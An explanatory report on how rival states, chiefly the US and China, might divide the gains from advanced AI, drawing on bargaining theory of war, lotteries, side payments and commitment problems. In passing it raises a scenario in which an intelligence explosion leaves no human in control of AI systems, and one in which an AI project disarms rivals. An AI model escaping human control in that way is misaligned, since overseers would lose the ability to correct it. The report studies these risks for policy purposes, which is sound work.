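# Dividing the gains from advanced AI among rivals: shared ownership, benefit sharing and side payments

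## What the AI prize consists of and what it means to divide it

Several companies and governments are trying to build AI systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, including the work of building better AI. Some of those involved expect that whoever succeeds first will gain so much that coming second will be worth little. Proposals to divide the gains among rivals respond to that expectation, since a party that is sure of a good share whoever wins has less reason to race, sabotage the leader or attack it. The proposals range from cash payments and shares in foreign companies to jointly run laboratories and computing centres that no government can switch on alone. The rivals are mainly the United States and China, followed by other states and, in some proposals, the companies themselves.

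The prize is everything a leader in advanced AI could gain: income, use of the systems, military security, and control over later decisions. A promise to share it is easy to make while the parties are roughly equal, but every proposal has to address whether the weaker party would still receive its share after the stronger party had become much stronger.

### Why a lead might take everything

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before criticizing that case. It defines AGI as systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The case for racing has four premises: someone can build AGI soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not has a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's safety and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage; and some other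 party is already racing or soon will be.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all others. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as having advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". AGI could produce such a lead through the economy. The systems would automate most labour, large numbers of them working together would speed up research and growth, and the resulting economic and technological superiority would turn into military superiority.

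The route is much shorter if there is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, suggest that the first project might then quickly automate over 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building comparable systems. They call this speculative and say it depends on how fast the explosion runs, how long it lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. They also think a private company is less likely than a government to become dominant, because the company's own government can watch it and take it over. The prize for companies is therefore probably mostly income and use.

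Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would bring domination. Progress may come in many small steps, so that a state would need to be, say, fifteen steps ahead of its rival rather than one. Leads of that size are hard to build if extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, and followers can train their own models on a leader's outputs or steal its technology. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 keeps out the best-resourced states. A government that saw itself falling hopelessly behind might also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres. An intelligence explosion could leave no human party in control of the systems, and then nobody would hold the advantage. They rightly call none of this conclusive. Much of it depends on pace, since a one-year lead means little if AI improves steadily but a great deal if the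 explosion happens within that year.

The risk of conflict, though, depends more on what governments believe than on whether they are right, because a government that thinks its rival is about to gain such an advantage has a motive for preventive war even if it is wrong. President Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

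Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the argument as payoff tables for two parties, each of which either races or holds back. The first three rows below are theirs, and the last is added here to show what dividing the prize would do.

| | Both hold back | One races alone (racer / other) | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 / 3 | 4 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| With catastrophic risks counted | 3 / 3 | 4 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
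| With domination also in doubt | 3 / 3 | 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| First row, if a lone racer hands over half | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |

In the first row, racing is better whatever the rival does. It yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. In the third row, racing is better only against a rival that races. In the last row, racing is never better than restraint, but all the payoffs in that row depend on the winner actually paying. The comparison is just an illustration, because it treats as amounts some numbers that were meant only as a ranking.

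### Four parts, two of them hard to split

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen (2024) sorts what the US government could offer other states into four categories: money and resources, access to frontier AI, national security, and "seats at the table". These correspond closely to the four parts of the prize, which behave very differently when divided.

Income is the easy part of the prize to divide. A treaty could give another state 3% or 3.1% of the profits of an index of AI companies, and an accountant could calculate the amount.

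Use of the systems can be divided nearly as easily. One model can serve many users at once, and the provider can adjust access in many ways. Justen's examples include offering a model one to three generations behind the best, limiting its speed or the number of copies that run in parallel, and selling access to a narrow medical model instead of a general one. Scarce computing capacity limits use, but people can measure that capacity in chips and hours and allot it.

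Security is different because it depends on how a state's capabilities compare with its rival's. Suppose AI-assisted surveillance lets one state find all of its rival's missile submarines, a possibility that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise. The rival may lose its ability to answer a nuclear strike, and no amount of money would restore even half of it. If the first state shared the surveillance technology, both would know that either could strike first, and both would be less safe than before. Some defensive goods avoid this problem, such as protection against bioweapons, which makes one state safer without exposing another. But Justen, who lists missile defence among the things worth sharing, also warns that it could upset existing deterrence.

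Control over later decisions may be the hardest part to split. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the first AGI project has to decide which principles its systems follow, and that the obvious arrangement is to let its governing board make the final decision. If one government wants those systems to block every competing project and another wants them to help its own project, they cannot do both. Splitting the votes does not split control, because a state with 30 of 100 votes in a body that decides by simple majority loses whenever the other 70 are united against it. Each state could instead govern the systems on its own territory, which works well until one state's systems can overpower the other's.

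### Conflict as failed bargaining

Scholars of war often treat fighting as failed bargaining. A settlement is a point $x$ on a line from 0 to 1, giving a share $x$ of the prize to side A and the remaining $1-x$ to side B. In a conflict, A wins the whole prize with probability $p$, and the two sides suffer losses of $c_A$ and $c_B$, measured as fractions of the prize. Conflict here can mean war, sabotage, or a race in which everyone neglects safety.

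A can expect $p - c_A$ from conflict, so it prefers any settlement above that point. B can expect $1 - p - c_B$, so it prefers any settlement in which A gets less than $p + c_B$. The stretch between the two points is the bargaining range, the set of settlements that every side prefers to conflict. Its width is $c_A + c_B$, exactly what the conflict would destroy. With $p = 0.7$, $c_A = 0.1$ and $c_B = 0.15$, it runs from 0.60 to 0.85:

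```
0                                  0.60  0.70     0.85      1
|-----------------------------------[=====p========]--------|
all to B                            bargaining range     all to A
```

A settlement at 0.7 gives A 0.7 and B 0.3, so both do better than in conflict, which would give A 0.6 and B 0.15. The range of settlements that both prefer to conflict widens as the losses from conflict grow. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that an AI race carries several separate risks of catastrophe, that range should be wide, and it is puzzling that anyone would race.

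Rivals may fail to agree on a division because they disagree about the odds. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.8 and will accept no less than 0.7 of the prize, while B puts A's chances at 0.4 and will concede no more than 0.55. Each side sees a range of deals that should be acceptable to both, but no division meets both sides' actual limits. It is easy to imagine both sides being this optimistic about a technology that nobody has built yet.

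Indivisibility leads to conflict in another way, by removing the settlements inside the range without moving the range itself. If the whole prize must go to one side, the only possible divisions are 0 and 1, and both lie outside the range from 0.60 to 0.85. The sides therefore fight over something that both would rather have split. (B would give up without a fight only if $p + c_B$ reached 1, which would require B to be nearly certain to lose or to have a great deal to lose by fighting.) A good is indivisible in this sense when there is no split that all claimants prefer to fighting. That depends on the claimants as well as on the good, and security and control come much closer to being indivisible than income does.

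Even if a prize can be divided perfectly, a settlement that all sides prefer can fail because of a commitment problem, meaning that one side will later have reason to break the settlement and nothing will stop it from doing so.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

If income and use divide well and the other two parts badly, a leader will naturally offer income and use. Justen calls this benefit sharing, which gives others gains from AI without much changing the balance of power between giver and receiver. He uses "power sharing" for giving others capabilities or decision rights that do change that balance. Examples include the weights of a frontier model (the file of numbers that lets its holder run the model independently), offensive military technology, and a veto over how the leader develops and deploys its systems.

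He writes from the standpoint of US interests and wants the United States to get something in return for sharing benefits. Sharing might draw states into a coalition with common safety rules, or secure the US lead enough that American developers could slow down and test. He suspects that benefits would not be enough to meet the largest request, which is that China stop its own most advanced work. China could fear that the United States would break the deal, keep the technology and leave it "with little to show for its costly commitment", and might even attack data centres first.

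Justen admits that the line between benefit sharing and power sharing is fuzzy, because very lucrative financial benefits start to look like power sharing once they are irrevocable. For example, the leading state could permanently owe a rival 200 billion dollars a year from AI profits, and the rival could spend the money on its army.

If the leader can stop the payments, the rival's army depends on the goodwill of the state it is meant to deter. The rival keeps the weapons it has already bought, but the leader can cut off the money as soon as it objects to the purchases. If a third country already holds the capital, the leader cannot do this, and whether the money gives the rival power depends on what it can buy. If it buys advanced chips, engineers and drones in numbers that matter, the leader has shared power by handing over only cash. If the leader's systems can already defeat any army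 that money can buy, the same payments can fund hospitals and pensions but do not change the balance of power. The same transfer can therefore be power sharing in the early years and benefit sharing later, after the gap has opened, so goods cannot be sorted into these two categories just by whether they are, for example, money or model weights.

Justen notes that benefits the giver can revoke, such as online access to a model, require more trust than benefits it cannot. A weaker state could rely on a transfer that was large and irrevocable, but those same features bring the transfer closer to power sharing. A leader who wants to give benefits and keep all the power will therefore tend to offer the goods that a rival has least reason to count on. MacAskill and Hadshar come close to this position. They want countries outside the first AGI project to receive major benefits and credible assurances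 of their sovereignty, but they are reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the project.

Two arguments support that reluctance. Technology given to a rival can speed up the rival's dangerous projects. Justen mentions Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology and may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. A state that expects payment for slowing down may also speed up first so that it can demand a larger payment.

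### Where matters stand in late 2026

The United States leads in AI, but the size of its lead is disputed. Its companies have the best chips and a fast-growing stock of data centres, while Chinese companies compete with cheaper, openly released models that some American firms use, as Associated Press reported in September. Trump, who has good reason to give a high estimate, said the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

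China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Two days later, after President Xi's state visit to Washington, both sides announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a standing dialogue, with the next round due in November. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify its use or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

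Discussion in November again focused on AI's dangers. Before the meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders (APEC) in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred name for AI.) Trump told the APEC leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's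 *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Official statements contain little about dividing the gains. The September agreement mentions benefits only as a topic for the dialogue, which exists "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency. The Chinese account of the November meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), covers safety risks and human control but not who receives what.

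Xi has come closer to the subject elsewhere. In November 2025 he spoke of making AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In July 2026 he warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and offered to help developing countries build their AI capabilities, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The reported remarks don't specify what share any country would get, and he offered the help to poorer countries, not to a rival.

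Trump was blunter in September, when he said of American AI and China, "I'm not looking to open it up." On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported objections from two Chinese ministries.

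## Lotteries and side payments: settling over something that cannot be split

Two governments could agree on how to divide the income from AI and still fight over security and control, which are much harder to divide. The usual explanation is that when one side must get the whole prize, the other has nothing to gain from peace. Political scientists have found that rivals can get around this by drawing lots for the prize, or by having the side that takes it pay the side that gives it up.

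### Why an indivisible prize seems to make conflict rational

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a set of slides from a 2023 introductory course on international relations, lists indivisible goods as one of three causes of war, along with uncertainty and shifting power. The argument has four steps:

1. A side accepts a settlement only if it gets at least as much as it expects from conflict.
2. Both sides expect something from conflict, because both have some chance of winning.
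3. Nobody can split the prize, so the only possible settlements are "all to A" and "all to B".
4. Either settlement leaves one side with nothing. That side expects more from conflict, so it fights.

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1 that cannot be split. A would win a conflict with probability 0.7, and conflict would destroy 20% of the prize's value, whoever won. A then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from conflict, and B expects 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Neither will accept zero, so they fight, and their combined expected value is 0.8 instead of 1.

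Making conflict more destructive doesn't solve the problem by itself. If conflict destroyed 99% of the prize, B would still expect 0.003 from fighting, which is more than nothing. B would give way only if conflict also threatened things it already had, such as its cities. An AI catastrophe would threaten those too. A government that was frightened enough might therefore give up the prize without compensation, but one that thinks the danger is small will not.

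The third step is the weak one. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out the model that the MIT slides teach. He accepted indivisibility as a logically possible cause of war but found it less convincing than his other two explanations. His example of an indivisible good is a throne, since only one prince can be king of Spain. But governments usually negotiate over many things at once, and they can add money or concessions on other matters to make a deal acceptable. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. If an issue has only two possible outcomes, the parties can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families.

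Fearon admits that such deals are often unworkable in practice. A dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War, and he doubts that anyone thought of having the two candidates reign in turn. The idea would have broken too many conventions to be accepted at home. He concludes that when an issue can't be divided, the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the issue itself.

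Taking turns would work particularly badly for AI, because each handover requires the side in control to give it up, and a side with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse. Drawing lots would at least require the sides to comply only once.

### The costless lottery

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further than Fearon and argued that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. War over an indivisible good is a kind of lottery that damages both sides. For example, A might get the good with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The two sides could instead hold a costless lottery, a random draw that gives each the same chance of getting the good as war would, without the damage. Here, they could draw one ball from an urn containing 70 balls marked A and 30 marked B.

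A now expects 0.7 instead of 0.56, and B expects 0.3 instead of 0.24. Both do better, although nobody has split anything.

Odds other than 70 to 30 can also work. A gains from any draw that gives it more than a 56% chance, and B gains from any draw that gives it more than 24%, so both gain if the urn holds between 56 and 76 balls for A. The two sides therefore have a bargaining range over the odds, even though they can't divide the good itself.

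The proof covers more than war, and would also apply to a campaign of sabotage or a reckless race between laboratories. However complicated the struggle is, A wins the prize with some probability $p_A$ and B wins it with some probability $p_B$. If the struggle destroys a fraction $d_A$ of the prize's value when A wins and $d_B$ when B wins, A expects $p_A(1-d_A)$ of the original value and B expects $p_B(1-d_B)$. A lottery with the same probabilities gives them $p_A$ and $p_B$, which is more for both if the struggle would destroy some of the value whoever won.

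The argument for a lottery applies even to parties who enjoy risk. Fearon assumed that states are neutral or averse to risk, but Powell points out that the draw is no more or less of a gamble than the war it replaces. Even if a government considers half of the control over AI worthless and refuses every possible split, it should still prefer a 70% chance of full control without a war to the same chance with one.

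The proof requires both sides to agree on the odds. In the earlier example of two optimistic rivals, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. If conflict would destroy 20% of the prize's value, A won't accept less than a 64% chance in the draw, and B won't accept less than 48%. These add up to 112%, so no lottery can satisfy them both. Rivals who disagree about who is ahead in AI would have to settle that disagreement first.

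### Who would obey the draw after losing?

If B loses the draw, it gets nothing, but it can still expect 0.24 from conflict. If A loses, it can expect 0.56 from conflict. Whoever loses therefore has a reason to fight, and both sides know this before they draw. If the loser is sure to fight, A can expect 0.56 and B 0.24, the same as if they had never held the draw.

Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration between companies. Arbitration saves both companies the cost of a trial, but only if the loser can't ignore the result or go to court anyway. He concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because there are agreements both sides prefer to war and the difficulty is getting the two sides to keep them. That leaves two of Fearon's three explanations for war, lack of information and inability to commit.

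A lottery is more fragile than an ordinary split because the loser has nothing to lose by breaking it, so it can fail even if nobody's strength changes. In a split where A holds 70% of the prize and B holds 30%, both have more than conflict would give them, and neither has a reason to reopen the deal as long as their relative strength stays the same.

The sides could try to fix this by making deposits that they would forfeit if they disobeyed. B would have to deposit more than 24% of the prize's value and A more than 56%. For a prize as large as advanced AI, each side may own less than it would have to deposit. They would also need someone to hold the deposits whom neither side could rob, even after winning the prize.

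A better solution is to draw lots for only part of the prize. Suppose the sides can first divide 80% of it, with A taking 56% of the whole and B taking 24%. They then draw lots for the remaining 20%. The loser still has exactly what it could expect from conflict, so it has no reason to fight. On these assumptions, a lottery can be self-enforcing as long as the part at stake is worth no more than what the conflict would destroy.

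Rivals could therefore reasonably draw lots to decide which country hosts a joint laboratory or appoints its first director. Lots are much less suited to deciding who has final control of the systems. Control may be worth far more than 20% of the prize, and it may also make the winner more likely to win a later fight, so that the loser's 24% is no longer safe. The Mafia's lotteries probably had an advantage here, since a family that lost one contract kept its other business and could hope to win the next draw, whereas there might be only one draw for a decisive lead in AI.

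The loser would also have to stop training its most advanced systems, which would be difficult while it still had its data centres, engineers and unfinished models and could continue in secret. The rivals could reduce this danger by giving up their chips before the draw, when neither knew who would lose. But then somebody would have to guard the chips, and the arrangement for guarding them would matter more than the promise to obey the draw.

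### Paying the side that gives up the prize

A side payment is a transfer of something else of value to the party that gives up the disputed good. Suppose the prize is worth 100, with the same odds and destruction as before, and A takes all of it and pays B. B can expect 24 from conflict, so it will accept no less. A can expect 56, so it will pay at most 44. Any payment between 24 and 44 leaves both at least as well off as fighting.

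With a payment of 30, A ends up with 70 and B with 30. The costless lottery would give them the same amounts on average, but with the payment both are sure to get something. Instead of paying money, A could open its markets to B or give way in another dispute, which is what Fearon means by linking issues.

Side payments also have an advantage when one side would make better use of the prize. Suppose it is worth 100 to A but only 60 to B, perhaps because B has fewer data centres to run the systems on. B then expects 0.3 × 0.8 × 60 = 14.4 from conflict and will settle for any larger sum. A lottery would give B the prize 30% of the time, for an average value of 88. A side payment leaves the prize with A, where it is worth 100.

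The difficulty with AI is where the money comes from. The United States could pay for Alaska without first earning anything from Alaska. Most of the value of advanced AI doesn't exist yet, and A can pay for it in only two ways:

- It can pay beforehand, out of what it already owns. If A can raise 10, it is 14 short of the least that B will accept.
- It can pay afterwards, out of the prize. Then there is plenty of money, but B has only a promise, and the promise falls due when A is stronger than it has ever been.

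Borrowing doesn't solve this problem. A lender who advances the other 14 also has to be repaid out of the prize, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not honour its debts.

The gap could be enormous. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask what good policy would look like if machines far more capable than people arrived this century. In one of their examples, the world economy grows to about 6 quadrillion dollars a year. If B wanted 24% of that, no government could pay even one year's share in advance, because it would be about 1.4 quadrillion dollars, more than 17 times what the whole world produced in 2017.

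Paying beforehand is risky for A as well, because B could take the money and carry on with its own project. The sides can limit this risk with instalments, for example if A pays 2.4 each time B closes a tenth of its advanced computing capacity. If either side cheated, the other would lose only one step's worth. But the instalments still add up to 24, and if A has only 10, it will run out of money after the fourth. By then B will have closed 40% of its capacity and will be in a worse position to demand the rest.

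### Why a sure share can be worth more than a chance at everything

The calculations so far assume that twice as much of the prize is twice as good, but for many purposes it isn't. A poor country's first hospital changes more lives than its thousandth. A simple way to represent these diminishing returns is to value a share $x$ of the prize at $\sqrt{x}$.

Half of the prize for certain is then worth $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, while an even chance of all or nothing is worth only 0.5. A party with these preferences would prefer any sure share above a quarter to the gamble, because $\sqrt{0.25}$ is 0.5. The table applies the same assumption to A and B.

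| | A, constant returns | B, constant returns | A, diminishing returns | B, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Costless lottery | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Sure split, 70 to 30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

Both sides clearly prefer the split to the lottery when returns are diminishing, and the weaker side gains more from it. The two are equally good if returns are constant.

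This also makes side payments cheaper. B values conflict at about 0.27, the same as a sure share of only 7.2%, since $\sqrt{0.072}$ is about 0.27. B will therefore accept 7.2 out of 100, where it previously demanded 24. By the same calculation, A needs to keep only 39.2, so it would pay up to 60.8. The range of acceptable payments has grown from 24–44 to 7.2–60.8. Fearon notes more generally that risk aversion widens the bargaining range and would leave some range even if war cost nothing.

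If A can raise only 10 today, it can buy off a rival with diminishing returns but not one with constant returns. A shortage of advance money is therefore less serious the more quickly the rival's wants are satisfied.

Bostrom and colleagues think many wants would be satisfied quickly. They point out that nobody knows for certain when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it. Since most parties have diminishing returns to wealth, most would gain from something like insurance, in which the winners share part of their gains with the losers. They make a similar argument about power. Most people would prefer certain control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, even though the average is one life in both cases.

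They describe some values as resource-satiable, meaning that limited resources can satisfy them almost completely. After about six doublings of the world economy, 5% of its output would be enough to pay every person $40,000 a year and provide excellent healthcare. If one state became rich enough, 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world a good life. Whether that state gave 0.1% or nothing would then matter much more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. They recommend making sure that the share isn't zero, which supports a guaranteed minimum rather than a lottery. Neither they nor Fearon nor Powell propose a lottery for AI itself.

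The argument is stronger for citizens than for governments. A person with a good income and good healthcare may not want much more, but a government that compares its army with its rival's may want every additional chip. Fearon thinks few leaders like to gamble when they might lose a war, because they want to keep their territory and power. That seems right for leaders who think they might lose, but insurance is less attractive to a leader who is confident of winning. The longer one country stays ahead, the clearer it will be which country needs the insurance.

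The weaker side will also accept much less as its chance of winning falls. If A's chance of winning rises to 95%, a rival with diminishing returns will settle for 0.2 out of 100. A might still be willing to pay up to 27.8 to avoid a destructive conflict, but it has little reason to offer that much when its rival would accept far less.

### When what a rival wants is to be first

Bostrom and colleagues limit their argument to values that nobody directly opposes and that compete with other values only for resources. The wish to be the world's leading power meets neither condition. If the United States and China each want to be first, no amount of economic growth will satisfy them both.

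A lottery can in principle allocate first place, because nothing has to be split, but the loser then has a strong reason to defy the result. A side payment can work if the loser cares enough about other things to accept second place in return, but it works badly if second place means being at the winner's mercy. Money is of little use to a government that expects its rival to overthrow it, so the payment would have to include some protection that the winner couldn't withdraw.

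A more hopeful possibility is that a rival mainly wants to avoid being dominated. Suppose each side values domination at 1, being dominated at 0, and a secure balance in which neither dominates at 0.8. Both would clearly prefer the balance to conflict, which gives them 0.56 and 0.24. They could settle even though supremacy is indivisible, because neither side would get it. They would still need a way to check that neither was secretly trying to break out of the balance.

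A rival that values the balance at 0.1 and domination at 1 is harder to satisfy. In Powell's account of 1939, learning more about the other side made war more likely. Britain was unwilling to concede even the least that Germany would accept, and the British government became increasingly sure of this after Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's wish to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

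It is not obvious whether the United States and China want to dominate each other or are afraid of being dominated. A government with either motive might talk of "winning" at AI.

### Indivisible by choice, or as a bluff

Some scholars think the parties themselves make a good indivisible. Goddard (2006), in *Uncommon Ground*, argues that whether a territory appears indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims to it when negotiating. They choose justifications to win an advantage, but the choice has effects they didn't intend. Some justifications let each side recognise the other's claim as legitimate, while others lock both sides into positions they can't reconcile. Her cases are Jerusalem, Ireland, Kosovo and Kashmir. In a later passage, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), she adds Taiwan to the places people wrongly take to be indivisible by nature.

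According to Powell, the political scientist Ron Hassner argues that the longer a territorial dispute lasts, the more the parties come to see the territory as indivisible. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* takes a more optimistic view of the hardest of these disputes, those over sacred land, based on research into the evolution and psychology of religion.

If AI is similar, governments have a reason to discuss the division of gains before their publics come to see leadership in AI as national destiny. A leader who has told voters for years that the winner takes everything will find it hard to explain why a rival should get 30%. A lottery would be even harder to explain, because few voters would accept losing their country's future in a random draw, even if they might accept a painful compromise.

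Land that two peoples consider sacred might become divisible if they came to think about it differently. But if one state's AI systems can find all of another's missile submarines, the first state has an advantage however either side describes it. Describing AI differently could make income, access and some decisions easier to share, but it wouldn't restore the other state's ability to deter an attack.

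A government may also claim that the prize is indivisible in order to get a better price. When any payment between 24 and 44 is acceptable, B gains up to 20 by convincing A that it will never sell cheaply. It can make the claim more credible by making it harder for itself to back down. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a leader who promises her citizens that she won't back down, so that she might lose the next election if she did.

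Publicly promising to hold to a limit works well when one side does it but badly when both do. Suppose B has publicly promised to accept no less than 40, and A to pay no more than 28. A payment of 34 would leave both better off than conflict, but neither can agree to it without breaking its word. Leaders who negotiate in secret can avoid this problem because they have made no public promise to break.

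Offering a binding lottery with the same odds as a war is a rough way to test whether a government is bluffing when it says it can't accept any division. If it truly can't, it should still prefer the lottery, which avoids the war's destruction. A government that rejects the lottery may be holding out for more money, but it may also dispute the odds, doubt that the loser would obey, or find gambling for the prize unacceptable at home.

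## How a shift in power breaks a deal

A lottery and a side payment both run into the commitment problem, because one side has to keep its word when it could do better by breaking it. The problem is worst when there is a power shift, a change in what each side could get by force or by acting alone. A side that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise to keep bargaining as if it were still weak.

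The declining side, the one that expects to lose power relative to its rival, may well be stronger today. It must decide whether to trust its rival's promises or use its strength while it still has it.

### Why the declining side might fight now

Powell models the prize as a stream of gains, worth 1 in each period, which two sides have to divide repeatedly. A period is the time between one opportunity to renegotiate or attack and the next. Both sides care somewhat less about later gains. With a discount factor $\delta$ of 0.9, a gain in the next period counts for 0.9 of the same gain today, and one in the period after that for 0.81. The whole stream is then worth $V = 1/(1-\delta) = 10$.

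In any period, either side can start a conflict that settles for good who gets the stream but destroys part of it. Let $M_R$ be what the rising side could expect from a conflict now, $M_R'$ what it could expect from a conflict in the next period, and $M_D$ what the declining side could expect now. The declining side can reason as follows:

1. It can get $M_D$ by fighting now, so it will accept nothing less.
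2. The most its rival can hand over today is the whole of today's gains, which is 1.
3. In the next period, its rival could take $M_R'$ by force, so no promise to accept less than that is believable. That leaves at most $V - M_R'$ for the declining side, which is worth $\delta(V - M_R')$ today.
4. If $1 + \delta(V - M_R')$ is less than $M_D$, no believable offer is large enough, and the declining side fights.

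Since $V = 1 + \delta V$, the condition for failure can be rearranged into the form Powell uses:

$$\delta M_R' - M_R > V - (M_R + M_D)$$

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. Bargaining fails when the shift is larger than the surplus.

Suppose each side has an even chance of winning today and conflict would destroy 20% of the stream. The declining side can then expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.0 from fighting now. The table shows the most it could get by waiting.

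| Rising side's chance of winning next period | What it could then take by force | What that leaves | Value of the remainder today | Total with all of today's gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.68 | 5.68 |
| 0.95 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 2.16 | 3.16 |
| 0.95, and conflict no longer destroys anything | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.45 |

If the rival's chance of winning rises only to 0.6, the declining side can get up to 5.68 by waiting, compared with 4.0 by fighting now, so a deal is possible. If the chance rises to 0.95, waiting brings at most 3.16, and the declining side does better to fight. Fighting becomes the better choice once the chance exceeds about 0.83. The last row is the most worrying for AI, because a state that could disarm its rival without bloodshed would be almost sure to win and would lose little by fighting.

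These totals are the best the declining side could hope for, because they assume that the rising side will later take only what it could get by force and leave the rest. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell instead gives the rising side all the bargaining power, so the declining side gets no more than fighting would bring. Then even the rise to 0.6 breaks the deal. The declining side would get 1 today and 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2 from the next period on, which is worth 2.88 today. The total is 3.88, slightly less than the 4.0 it could get by fighting now. If the rising side has all the bargaining power, a deal in this example can survive only if that side's chance of winning stays below about 0.58. Between 0.58 and 0.83, the deal's survival depends on how much the rising side concedes beyond what its rival could get by fighting.

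The speed of the shift also matters. Suppose the rival's chance still reaches 0.95 but takes three periods instead of one. The declining side could receive everything during those three periods, which is worth 2.71 today, and then a share worth 2.4 at that point, or 1.75 today. The total is 4.46, which is enough to make a deal possible again.

Negotiating can itself shift power, because a side that talks gives its rival the chance to strike first. Suppose fighting would destroy 20% of the stream of gains, and each side would have a more than 62.5% chance of winning if it attacked first. Each could then expect more than half of the original stream from a surprise attack, and no division can give both sides more than half. Sabotage and cyberattacks may give AI rivals such a first-strike advantage.

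### Shrinking the shift or making a breach costly

In the second row of the table, the declining side is 0.84 short of what it could get by fighting. Powell points out that foreign aid or access to capital markets can help by giving the rising side more to hand over now. A gift of 0.84 from a third country would close the gap, but that is 84% of what the prize yields in a period. In the last row, the gap is 2.55 times what the prize yields in a period.

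A deal could instead impose a loss on the side that breaks it. For a settlement to be possible again, the rising side's expected gain from force would have to fall to about 6.7. That would take a loss of 0.9 in the second row and 2.8 in the last. The loss must also still matter after the shift in power. For example, a threat to stop selling food to a country would do little to deter it once it can feed itself.

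The remaining option is to make the shift smaller. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state that frightens its rival doesn't just give up some of its future strength. He proves that no shift is large enough to cause war if the two states can freely trade the sources of their power as well as the prize. If the rising side in the example gives up enough to keep its chance near 0.6, the declining side doesn't need to attack now.

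States have made bargains like this. After the First World War, the United States was building a navy "second to none", which alarmed Britain. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Americans scrapped both finished and unfinished ships. Three decades later, France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. This let West Germany's economy grow while making it harder for the country to use that growth to rearm unnoticed.

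Chadefaux also identifies two obstacles to such bargains. The first is that a state can't hand over its experience or unlearn what it knows, the way it can scrap a ship. He thinks this is less serious than it looks, because knowledge creates military power mostly in combination with material things. For AI, that is a reason to bargain over chips and data centres, although better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed for a given system. The second obstacle is harder to overcome, because the same resources often produce both wealth and power. He suggests that China might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. If AI systems were curing diseases and running a country's factories, it would be at least as hard to persuade its government to give them up on the grounds that they could also help to plan a war.

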